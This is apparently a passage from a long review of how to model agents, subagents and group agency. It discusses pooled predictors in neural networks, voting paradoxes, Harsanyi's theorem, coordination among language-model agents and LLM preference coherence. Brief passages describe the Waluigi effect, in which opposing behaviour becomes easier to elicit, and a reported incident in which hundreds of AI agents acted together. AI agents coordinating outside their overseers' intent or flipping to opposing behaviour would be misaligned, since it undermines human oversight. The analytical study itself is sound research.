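| Alice lets Bob decide | Cake | Pie |

The team has two options, cake and pie. If Bob picks pie, Alice's three options lead the team to choose cake, pie and pie, respectively. If he picks cake, they lead to cake, pie and cake. In both cases Alice's choice helps determine the team's, so she is a subagent of the team.

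The definition also covers commitments. If Alice promises not to leave the decision to Bob, she loses the third row. Garrabrant counts Alice after the promise as a subagent of Alice before it, because she has only some of her earlier options. Bob's choice no longer matters, so the two columns are now identical. Removing the duplicate leaves an agent that chooses between cake and pie. This is the same frame as the team's, so the team is also a subagent of Alice.

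A committee's utilities can't represent these differences in power. Each part of the deer can prevent any move, but neither can ensure one. In the dessert example, Alice can ensure either dessert, while Bob can ensure neither. The frame describes these powers without attributing any preferences to Alice or Bob. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a group's options can differ from its members' options, while standard theories of group choice have everyone rank the same alternatives. But the frame can't predict which dessert the team will choose, and a subagent in this sense may have no goals at all.

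### A neural network as a pool of predictors

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the parts of a network by what they predict. Each part $i$ is a probability distribution $P_i$ over possible outputs, such as the next token. They assume that a part favours the outputs it considers likely, so its utility for output $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. The whole network combines the parts by logarithmic pooling:

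$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They chose this rule partly because many networks add up scores for each output before converting them into probabilities, and adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. A part gains from joining the pool if

$$\Delta_i=\sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o)-\sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o)>0.$$

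All the parts can gain if there are at least three possible outputs. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question, make a joke or refuse, and has two equally weighted parts:

| | Answer | Joke | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Part 2 | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Each part gains about 0.19 bits, because both favour the same answer and the pool gives it more often than either would alone. But the first part's jokes have almost disappeared. This measure treats a part as better off when its most likely output becomes more frequent, so it would be a poor measure for a part that really wants to joke one time in ten.

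With only two possible outputs, the parts can't all gain. If one part gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9, logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives it about 0.79. The first part gains 0.11 bits, but the second loses 0.36. If the parts favour opposite answers, both lose. Lee and colleagues also prove that the parts can't all gain under linear pooling, which averages the probabilities and amounts to picking one part at random to decide. Even with logarithmic pooling and many outputs, for some sets of parts, no choice of weights benefits them all.

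The most important theorem for a modeller is that any distribution can be divided into any number of different parts. For two equally weighted parts, multiplying the distribution's probabilities by arbitrary positive factors gives the first and dividing them by the same factors gives the second, once each is rescaled to add up to 1. Pooling the two parts gives back the original. A modeller therefore can't tell from a network's output probabilities which parts the network has, or whether it has any.

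Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model towards a behaviour such as helpfulness can make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. They prove that if training gives a helpful part more weight, keeps the total output almost unchanged and doesn't weaken other parts that agree with the helpful one, then some opposing part must gain weight. This is largely because something has to cancel the helpful part's extra influence to keep the output almost the same. They also prove that, for small changes, bringing out the opposing part and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than strengthening the helpful part alone.

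These results are mathematical, and the paper doesn't report experiments on a trained network. Lee and colleagues say that the parts in their theory don't have to correspond to any circuit or recognisable persona.

### Testing whether the parts are worth adding

Describing one agent as several subagents adds adjustable parameters, so the description will often fit past behaviour better even if the subagents aren't real. The modeller should compare it with a description of a single agent that makes random errors, and penalise each description for its number of adjustable parameters.

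Suppose the deer gets ten chances to make each of the 12 possible moves between W, X, Y and Z, and one time in ten it does the opposite of what the committee would do. The single-agent description gives the deer a utility for each place and a reluctance to move, and its probability of moving rises smoothly with the gain in utility. The table compares the observed behaviour with the best fit of each description.

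| Move | Observed | Committee | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y to Z, or X to W | 90% | 90% | 46% |
| Y to W, or X to Z | 10% | 10% | 46% |
| Between X and Y, or between W and Z | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| From W or Z to X or Y | 10% | 10% | 6% |

The negative log-likelihood of the 120 decisions is about 56 bits for the committee and 80 for the single agent, so the committee fits better by 24 bits. The committee model has seven adjustable numbers (three differences in utility for each part and an error rate), and the single-agent model has four. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits per adjustable number for $N$ decisions, or about 3.5 bits here. The penalty for the committee's three extra numbers is about 10 bits, which leaves it ahead by more than 13. With only 30 decisions in the same proportions, the committee would fit better by about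 6 bits but have an extra penalty of about 7, so the modeller should prefer the single agent.

New options provide a stronger test. Suppose the experimenter adds a fifth place, worth 2 to the food part and 3 to the cover part. The committee model predicts that the deer will usually leave W for it but rarely leave Z, which has more food. The fitted single agent values W and Z equally, so it predicts that the deer will be equally willing to leave either.

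Even if the committee predicts better, its members may be only a convenient summary of the deer's behaviour. Interventions can provide evidence that they are separate parts. If the experimenter removes all signs of predators and the cover part stops influencing the deer's choices, the deer should start moving from X or W to Y or Z and stop moving from X to W. A claim that a trained network contains shards needs the same kind of test.

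## Deciding whether a group is an agent

A modeller studying a court, a firm or a team of AI agents already knows that the members are agents and has to find out whether they form a larger one. They may not, even if every member is perfectly reasonable. With a deer, the modeller starts from one animal and asks whether treating it as several subagents would explain its choices better.

### Three judges and a contract

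*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court of three judges that has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract ($p$) and the defendant breached it ($q$).

| | Valid contract ($p$) | Breach ($q$) | Liable ($p$ and $q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
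| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but no consistent set of beliefs fits the majority's verdicts. If the court votes on all three questions, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable.

The court could instead vote on the first two questions and draw the conclusion from the results. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three think each condition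 is met, so a group that reasons from the majority's view of the conditions makes the sacrifice anyway.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of views if it has to work for any combination of consistent individual views, give every member the same influence, and decide every question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question. A group that wants complete and consistent views must therefore be ready to override the majority on some question.

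Every way for the group to avoid contradicting itself has a drawback. It could let one member decide everything, or it could require a larger majority. With $k$ questions, the group never contradicts itself if it adopts a view only when more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members share it. For the court, which has three questions and three judges, this means all three judges must agree. Since they are not unanimous on any question, the court would decide nothing.

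Majority voting does work if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that the yes votes on each question are all at one end, because the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The judges can't form such a row. The first two questions would require Judge 3 to stand in the middle, but the only vote for liability would then be in the middle instead of at one end.

In later work on group agency, List and Pettit argue that a rational group's view on a question generally has to depend on what its members think about several questions. A modeller can check whether a particular court works this way. Suppose Judge 1 comes to doubt that the contract was valid. Judge 1 already voted against liability, so no judge's vote on liability changes. But if the court bases its verdict on its majority views on the first two questions, it loses its majority for a valid contract and its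 verdict changes to "not liable".

To be an agent, a group also has to be consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and if it votes against, it might be left with promises it can't all keep. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a group agent needs a procedure for forming collective judgements, which is why a random crowd of pedestrians isn't one. Requiring perfect consistency seems too strict, because we count people as agents even though they contradict themselves. A better test is whether the group revises its views when somebody points out a contradiction.

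### Adding up what the members want

Harsanyi proved a theorem about group goals in 1955. Suppose the members and the group all maximise expected utility and assign the same probabilities to events. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, so that whenever every member is indifferent between two options, the group is too. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

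$$U=w_1U_1+w_2U_2+\dots+w_nU_n+b.$$

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, it can't give all of them negative weights.

The proof starts from unanimity, which implies that two options with the same expected utility for every member must also have the same value for the group. The group's utility therefore depends only on the members' utilities. Tossing a fair coin between two options gives each member the average of their two utilities, and it must give the group the average of its two utilities as well. A function that always preserves averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

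The theorem rules out some familiar behaviour. Suppose a family has one concert ticket and two children who want it equally. Many parents would rather toss a coin than give the ticket to either child. But an expected utility maximiser never values a coin toss above both of its possible results, so such a family doesn't fit the formula unless the children care about how their parents decide.

The weights are also hard to interpret because, as Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, one can't separate them from the members' utilities. If we double one child's utility function and halve that child's weight, the family's choices stay the same. A modeller who observes only these choices can't say that one child counts twice as much as the other without an independent way of comparing their utilities.

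For descriptive work, the theorem's main limitation is that it assumes the group maximises expected utility, so it can't show that a real group does. Wentworth's financial markets consist of traders but generally have no utility function. The group of employees that reasons its way to an unwanted sacrifice has consistent views but violates unanimity. The employees' agreement is unusual, though, because each opposes the sacrifice for a different reason.

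### When the members disagree about the facts

Members of real groups often assign different probabilities to the same event. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that this changes what the group should want. They study people who set up an agent, such as a robot or a company, to act for all of them. Critch and Russell look for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for another, with each member judging by their own beliefs.

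In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9\cdot 30=27$. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot that maximised a fixed-weight sum of their utilities couldn't give them both 27.

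Critch and Russell prove that the weights in a Pareto-optimal policy must change with the evidence. After the group observes $o$, member $i$'s weight is proportional to

$$w_i\,P_i(o),$$

where $w_i$ is the starting weight and $P_i(o)$ is the probability that the member gave to the observation in advance. For example, suppose two members start with equal weights and give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the event happens, the first member's weight becomes

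$$\frac{0.5\cdot 0.8}{0.5\cdot 0.8+0.5\cdot 0.2}=0.8,$$

and the second member's becomes 0.2. If it doesn't happen, the weights are the other way round. After two such events, with the same predictions each time, the first member has a weight of about 0.94.

A small change in weight may not affect what the group does. In the cake example, the robot should give Alice the whole cake only if her weight is above two-thirds, because $30w$ must exceed 20. If she had been 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, her weight after a red cake would be 0.6, and the robot should still divide the cake equally. If the members have the same beliefs, the weights never change, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) also shows, and Harsanyi's formula holds.

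This makes the group's goal easy to misread. Someone who watched the robot favour Alice after red cakes and Bob after green ones might conclude that the group cares about colour. Critch and Russell also prove that a Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for a single agent that believes a hidden coin toss, weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$, determined whether it should adopt Alice's beliefs and utility function or Bob's. That agent would treat every observation as evidence about how the coin landed. So a group settling its bets can look from the outside just like one agent gradually learning what it values.

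The theorem assumes that the members know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and keep to their agreement. In practice, Bob has a reason to reopen negotiations as soon as he sees a red cake. The theorem therefore describes what a group must do to avoid missing shared gains, and only observation can show whether real groups do it. A firm that listens more to managers whose forecasts came true may just expect their next forecasts to be better. To find evidence of shifting weights, a modeller would have to check whether those managers also gain influence over decisions that don't depend on forecasts, such as whose department gets the larger offices.

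### Agents at several scales

Both theorems derive the group's goals from its members' goals, but real groups also change what their members want. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, discusses this problem, which he calls hierarchical agency, with Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Following Dennett, he counts a system as an agent if describing it in terms of goals is short and efficient. A firm, its departments and its employees can then all be agents at the same time.

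Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole is the same kind of thing as its parts, so that the theory can be applied again one level up. Theories of voting don't provide this, because they turn the members' preferences into something like a decision or a contract. They also make it hard to express statements like "the firm wants its employees to be more loyal". In models of markets, influence runs in both directions, but the traders interact only by trading, and richer or cleverer traders can push others out. Cartesian frames leave out goals.

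Kulveit gives the example of a cult, which he says takes agency away from its members. The members approve of what they are doing and share the cult's goals, so Harsanyi's formula would fit the cult perfectly, as it would a club founded by friends who already shared a goal. To tell the two apart, a modeller needs to know how the members got their goals and what they could still do on their own. Unlike a cult, a well-functioning family makes its members more capable of getting what they want, according to Kulveit. He acknowledges that measuring this formally is an open question and that his group is still looking for the mathematics. He hopes to develop it from active inference, a theory associated with Friston in which action and perception both reduce errors in prediction.

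Richard Ngo is looking for what he calls a scale-free theory of agency, in which a person is a coalition of parts and an institution is a coalition of people. The theory of pooled predictors that he developed with Lee and Kondor formalizes part of this. A pool of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so it can join a larger pool, as Kulveit requires. The pooling rule also makes the utility of the whole a weighted sum of the parts' utilities plus a constant, as in Harsanyi's formula. But joining a pool doesn't change a part, so the theory can't yet represent a cult, which changes its members. The broader idea that people and institutions are coalitions is still informal.

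The biologist Michael Levin applies similar ideas to cells and bodies. He compares agents by how far their goals extend in space and time. A single cell regulates its own interior and close surroundings. The cells in a salamander's leg can together regrow a lost limb and stop when it has the right shape, although no single cell can detect that shape. In Levin's account, cells pursue this larger goal because they exchange electrical and chemical signals, which make each cell respond to conditions elsewhere in the tissue. Cells that stop exchanging these signals may return to goals of their own, which is how he interprets some cancers.

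Biologists can test Levin's account by blocking the signals and checking whether the limb grows differently. Unlike the theorems, the account has no general formula for deriving a tissue's goal from the goals of its cells. Biologists instead infer that a certain shape is the goal by damaging the limb in different ways and seeing what the cells rebuild.

### Measuring a team of language models

Some researchers look for group agency in behaviour that one couldn't predict from the members separately. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for such behaviour with a guessing game. In each round, ten copies of GPT-4.1 name a number each, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see each other's guesses or find out how many are playing. If they all react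 the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles.

One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole predicts its own future with how well its parts do:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target, and $I$ is the information that one quantity provides about another.

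Suppose two lamps each switch on or off at random, except that they alternate between matching and differing from one step to the next. If $V$ is whether the lamps match, its present value predicts its next value perfectly, which is 1 bit of information. Neither lamp's state alone helps predict the next value, so $S=1$. Information that the parts provide only in combination is called synergy. If both lamps instead flash on and off together and $V$ is whether they are on, each lamp alone predicts $V$ perfectly, so their information is redundant and $S=1-2=-1$. A simple timer could control the lamps in both cases, so synergy doesn't prove agency. Riedl also warns that synergy arises in simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought.

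Riedl ran 200 games with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. As a control, Riedl compared the scores with scores from records shuffled to break either the link between an agent and its guesses or the timing between agents. A second measure was how much information any three agents' guesses gave about the group's next error. The table gives the $p$-values from tests of whether each measure was above zero after corrections for chance and for trends over time.

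| Prompt | Whole predicts more than the sum of its parts | Three agents predict the group's next error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | $1.5\times10^{-16}$ | 0.97 |
| With personas | $6.6\times10^{-7}$ | 0.85 |
| With personas and thinking about others | 0.02 | $3.5\times10^{-14}$ |

The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many games. In the comparison with shuffled records, only about 3.5% of individual games had a $p$-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 5%. A pooled result can still be strong if many games show a small effect in the same direction, but a modeller couldn't use this test to decide whether a particular team was integrated.

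The second measure complicates the idea that a group becomes an agent by being unpredictable from its members. The agents that thought about each other formed the most stable groups, and the next error of these groups was the easiest to predict from a few members. Adding a third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction. Riedl attributes this to the agents all aligning themselves with the group's feedback. Similarly, anyone who watches two rowers in a good crew can predict the boat's next move quite well.

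The three prompts led to about the same success rate. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better ($p=0.014$). Riedl found similar signs of synergy in groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 agents, while groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop the swings. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use measures like these before claiming that a team of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. That would improve on the usual evidence, which is that a team got a better score. But Riedl used only one game and didn't test whether ten agents do better than one.

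These measures also don't test whether the group has a goal. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adapt Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent to systems made up of language models, people and tools. Such a system must act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They argue that a system can meet these conditions to a higher degree than any of its members, but theirs is a position paper. One could test the last condition in the guessing game by secretly subtracting the agents' guesses from a large number instead of adding them up. A group that kept raising its guesses after "too low" would move further from the target and fail the test.

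### When many agents act together

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had acted together in an incident that July. This doesn't by itself make them one agent, because copies of the same model with similar instructions may do the same thing independently.

To rule this out, an experimenter could repeat a similar task in a closed simulation, both with and without letting the agents communicate. Suppose 100 agents have to choose between two equally good methods. When they can exchange messages, about 90 of them settle on the same method in each run, though the method varies between runs. Without messages, they split about evenly. So the messages must be coordinating them. But a flock of birds also coordinates its movements, so the experimenter still needs evidence of a common goal.

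For that, the experimenter could make the chosen method stop working and let only ten agents find out. If the other agents then change methods without having failed themselves, and some of them take over the work of any agents the experimenter removes, the group is adapting as a whole. Giving the agents conflicting instructions would reveal even more. The group might then act on a stable compromise, as Harsanyi's theorem describes, or it might contradict itself like the court. Even a group that passed all these tests might consist of separate agents that read each other's messages and cooperate when it suits them. As with the deer, a modeller would have to compare the two descriptions. Calling the group one agent is justified only if a single set of goals and beliefs predicts its behaviour in new situations better than a separate set for each agent does.

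## Measuring how accurate a model of an agent is

Comparing two descriptions of a system shows which one predicts better, but both may predict badly. MacDermott asked whether models of agency will be very accurate, like those of physics, or only rough, like those of economics. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, while economists can predict that a shop will sell more umbrellas if it cuts the price, but usually not which customers will buy them.

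### Realism about rationality

In 2018 Richard Ngo named the optimistic answer "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, quotes his description of it as a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in one line and prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because it depends on the whole body, all the genes and the environment. A realist about rationality expects a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, and probably an ideal decision theory as well.

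Ngo was sceptical at the time. He thought the burden of proof lay with the realists, because human and animal minds are messy, trained networks are too, and most things in the world have no neat formula. He accepted that we predict people quite well in daily life by treating them as having consistent beliefs and goals, but he doubted that this model would extend to much smarter agents. Extending it might be like using Newton's physics in place of relativity, which works except in extreme cases, or like a caveman reasoning about outer space from his experience of throwing stones.

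In reply, one commenter imagined two groups of early astronomers. The first insists that planets follow a simple rule and must therefore move in circles, while the second says that no simple rule will ever describe them. The first group is wrong about circles but is more likely to discover ellipses. Others cite Alan Turing, who worked out in 1936 what computers can and can't calculate, without experiments and before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. However, agents may be harder than computation to understand through theory alone. In the study of complex systems, researchers can prove some general results but have to find out the rest by observation and simulation.

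Biologists can estimate a gene's effect on fitness by counting offspring, and use it to make predictions without a formula for how the gene produces that effect. If carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than everyone else, and 1% of a population carries it, about 1.1% of the next generation will. A utility function inferred from an agent's choices could be useful in the same way, even if nobody can derive it from neurons or weights.

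The two sides describe their disagreement differently. Some researchers whom Ngo had in mind called his description a caricature, and said that giving up realism would hardly change their view of which research is worthwhile. Ngo later said the core of the dispute was how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems that people are worried about. He has since largely changed sides, and now thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. A general attitude of this kind is hard to test, but we can measure how accurate a particular model of a particular agent is.

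### The share of predictable behaviour that a model captures

The size of a model's error doesn't show how good the model is, because the available information may not be enough for anyone to predict well. Being right 55% of the time would be impressive for the direction of a share price and hopeless for the motion of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore compare a model's error with two others, the error of a naive guess and the smallest error that anyone could achieve with the same information:

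$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}.$$

If the naive error is 0.50 and the model's error is 0.32, the model has reduced the error by 0.18. The lowest achievable error is 0.30, so the largest possible reduction is 0.20, and the model is 90% complete.

One of their examples, retold here with umbrellas, shows why the comparison matters. A shopkeeper assumes that rain and cold each add 50 percentage points to the chance that a customer buys an umbrella. The table gives the real chances in two shops.

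| Weather | Shopkeeper's rule | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cold and dry | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Warm and wet | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Cold and wet | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the four kinds of weather are equally common, the rule's mean squared error is 0.125 in both shops. In the first shop, no rule that uses only rain and cold can do better. In the second, the best rule has an error of 0.045. Always guessing 50% gives an error of 0.25, so the shopkeeper's rule is 100% complete in the first shop and 61% complete in the second.

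The hard part is estimating the best achievable error. If many people have faced exactly the same situations, a researcher can estimate it with a lookup table, which predicts the average of what people did in each situation in the rest of the data. This works well for laboratory experiments in which everyone answers the same few dozen questions, but badly for situations that occur only once.

An earlier version of the work, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), applied the score to three kinds of human behaviour. In the first, 179 students stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. In the second, people chose one of three moves in a game they had never played. In the third, people tried to write random sequences of eight coin flips, and models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven.

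| Behaviour | Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | Expected utility | 11% |
| Valuing lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 95% |
| First move, in games where no move is always worse than another | Cognitive hierarchy | 68% |
| First move, in games where one move is much the best reply to a random opponent | Cognitive hierarchy | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips | Rabin and Vayanos's theory | 14% |

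Expected utility, the standard ideal of choice under risk, was hardly better than assuming that people value a lottery at its average payout. The version tested had one adjustable number, for risk aversion. Cumulative prospect theory also allows people to distort probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. With the numbers that best fit these students, the theory weights a 90% chance of the first prize as about 61%, and a 10% chance as about 14%. The 2021 manuscript reports a slightly lower completeness for the theory, 92%.

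The cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that some players move at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of these. For every game in the data, its prediction was simply the best reply to random play. According to Rabin and Vayanos's theory, people expect heads to follow tails too often. This theory is partly right, but a lookup table that used only the number of heads so far reached 59%, so people's sequences contain regularities that the theory misses.

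Even a complete model may predict individuals badly. In the lottery experiment, the naive error was about 104, prospect theory's was 67 and the lookup table's was 66. No model could do much better without using information about the person as well as the lottery. When the researchers sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the best achievable error in a similar test fell to about 55.

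The score also depends on the naive guess. For the 120 decisions of the deer with two subagents, the single-agent description had a negative log-likelihood of 80 bits, and the committee that generated the data had 56. Tossing a coin for each decision scores 120 bits, which makes the single-agent description 63% complete. But a naive guess based on how often the deer moves, which is 23% of the time, scores 94 bits, and with that baseline the same description is less than 40% complete. Scores for goal-directedness also use random guessing as the baseline, but they don't include the best achievable prediction.

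### When a good fit means little

A model may fit well because it is true or because it would fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) separates the two by fitting the model to random datasets, subject only to basic conditions such as people preferring more money to less. The model's restrictiveness is its error on each dataset divided by the error of a naive guess, averaged over all the datasets. A model that fits every dataset perfectly scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive guess scores 1.

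Prospect theory was not very restrictive. With only three adjustable numbers, it fitted most of the invented lottery data quite well, which makes its success with real people less impressive. A version with only the two numbers that distort probabilities was much more restrictive and fitted the real data almost as well. The cognitive hierarchy theory fitted most invented data badly and real data much better, so it probably captures a real regularity. Counting adjustable numbers, as the Bayesian information criterion does, would not have revealed the difference.

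*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds a version of completeness that scores a theory on its predictions over a range of parameter values, not just the best-fitting ones. A theory that allows many badly fitting values scores lower. This version better fits the situation of somebody who knows that an agent maximises some utility function but doesn't yet know which one.

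### How consistent people are

Economists have a separate measure of how close people come to maximising any stable utility function at all. Suppose someone with 100 coins buys basket A when basket B would have cost 90. Prices then change, and they spend 100 coins on B when A would have cost 90. Each choice seems to show that they prefer what they bought, so the two choices contradict each other. The contradiction disappears if we ignore any alternative that costs 90% of the budget or more, so the person's efficiency index is 0.9. Someone who never contradicts themselves scores 1.

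In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 choices of this kind. The average index was about 0.88, so most people were roughly but not perfectly consistent. People with a higher index also tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers controlled for income and education, which suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

A person can be highly consistent and still be hard to predict with a simple theory. The index measures whether some utility function fits the person's choices, while the completeness score measures how well a particular kind of utility function predicts them. For example, someone who always buys the basket with the most apples is perfectly consistent, but a theory based on average payouts would predict their choices badly.

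Flexible models that learn from data can do better than such theories. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on people's choices in around 10,000 gambling problems. Networks built around existing theories did best when data were scarce. With all the data, the best network was one that could let the value of one gamble depend on the alternative. The researchers used it to see what the older theories had left out and to find a simpler theory that predicted almost as well.

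Marcel Binz and colleagues went further in 2025 with Centaur, a language model they trained on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised theories in almost every experiment. Critics objected that predicting people's answers isn't the same as reproducing how they think. Some found that Centaur often still predicted the usual human answers after they removed or changed the instructions for a task, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers. This matters a great deal to a modeller who wants to know what people would do if the task were different, but it hardly matters for a completeness score, since a model like Centaur mainly helps to estimate how small the error can get.

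### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and several times over, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

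$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are ½, the language model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% if a coin toss settled each pair. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices better, and the value these models gave to a lottery was closer to the average value of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

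These results show that a utility function summarises the answers well, but it is less clear that it describes a goal, because the answers may depend on how the researchers ask. Suppose a model chooses $x$ every time when $x$ comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for $x$, although the order has a much larger effect than the outcomes. A model that always answers "A" chooses $x$ 50% of the time on average and looks indifferent. The forced choice also prevents a model from answering that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders because framing affects answers, and they report that larger models answer more consistently when the framing changes. A stricter test would fit the utilities to one wording and use them to predict the answers to another.

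The most quoted results depend on further assumptions. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived such rates by assuming that the utility of saving $N$ lives is $a\ln N+b$, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each country. Suppose $a=0.2$ for both countries and all the variances are ½. A tenfold exchange rate requires a difference of only $0.2\ln 10$, or 0.46, between the two values of $b$. A model with that difference would choose one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time. So a large exchange rate can come from a fairly weak tendency in the answers.

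Most of this evidence concerns what models say they prefer, and models answer even the open questions in words rather than actions. Even a perfect fit would leave the usual ambiguity about which reward produced the choices. To find out whether the utilities describe something that guides an agent's behaviour, a researcher would have to use them to predict what the agent does in a long task.

### Wrong goals and inconsistent behaviour

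When an AI system fails, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or no particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to separate these by running the same system on the same task many times. Bias is the difference between the average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the results around their average. With squared error,

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

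Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10.

| Answers over many runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 or 16, equally often | 13 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

The first two systems have the same error, but only the first always makes the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. For programming, they recorded which of a task's automatic tests each solution passed and compared those results with a perfect score.

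Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be partly because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual were more incoherent but about as accurate as the rest.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as network size increased, but bias fell faster, so the networks seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

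Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. If the third system in the table gave the average of four answers each time, its variance would fall from 9 to 2.25, and its error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. An agent that acts in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo an action and average several attempts.

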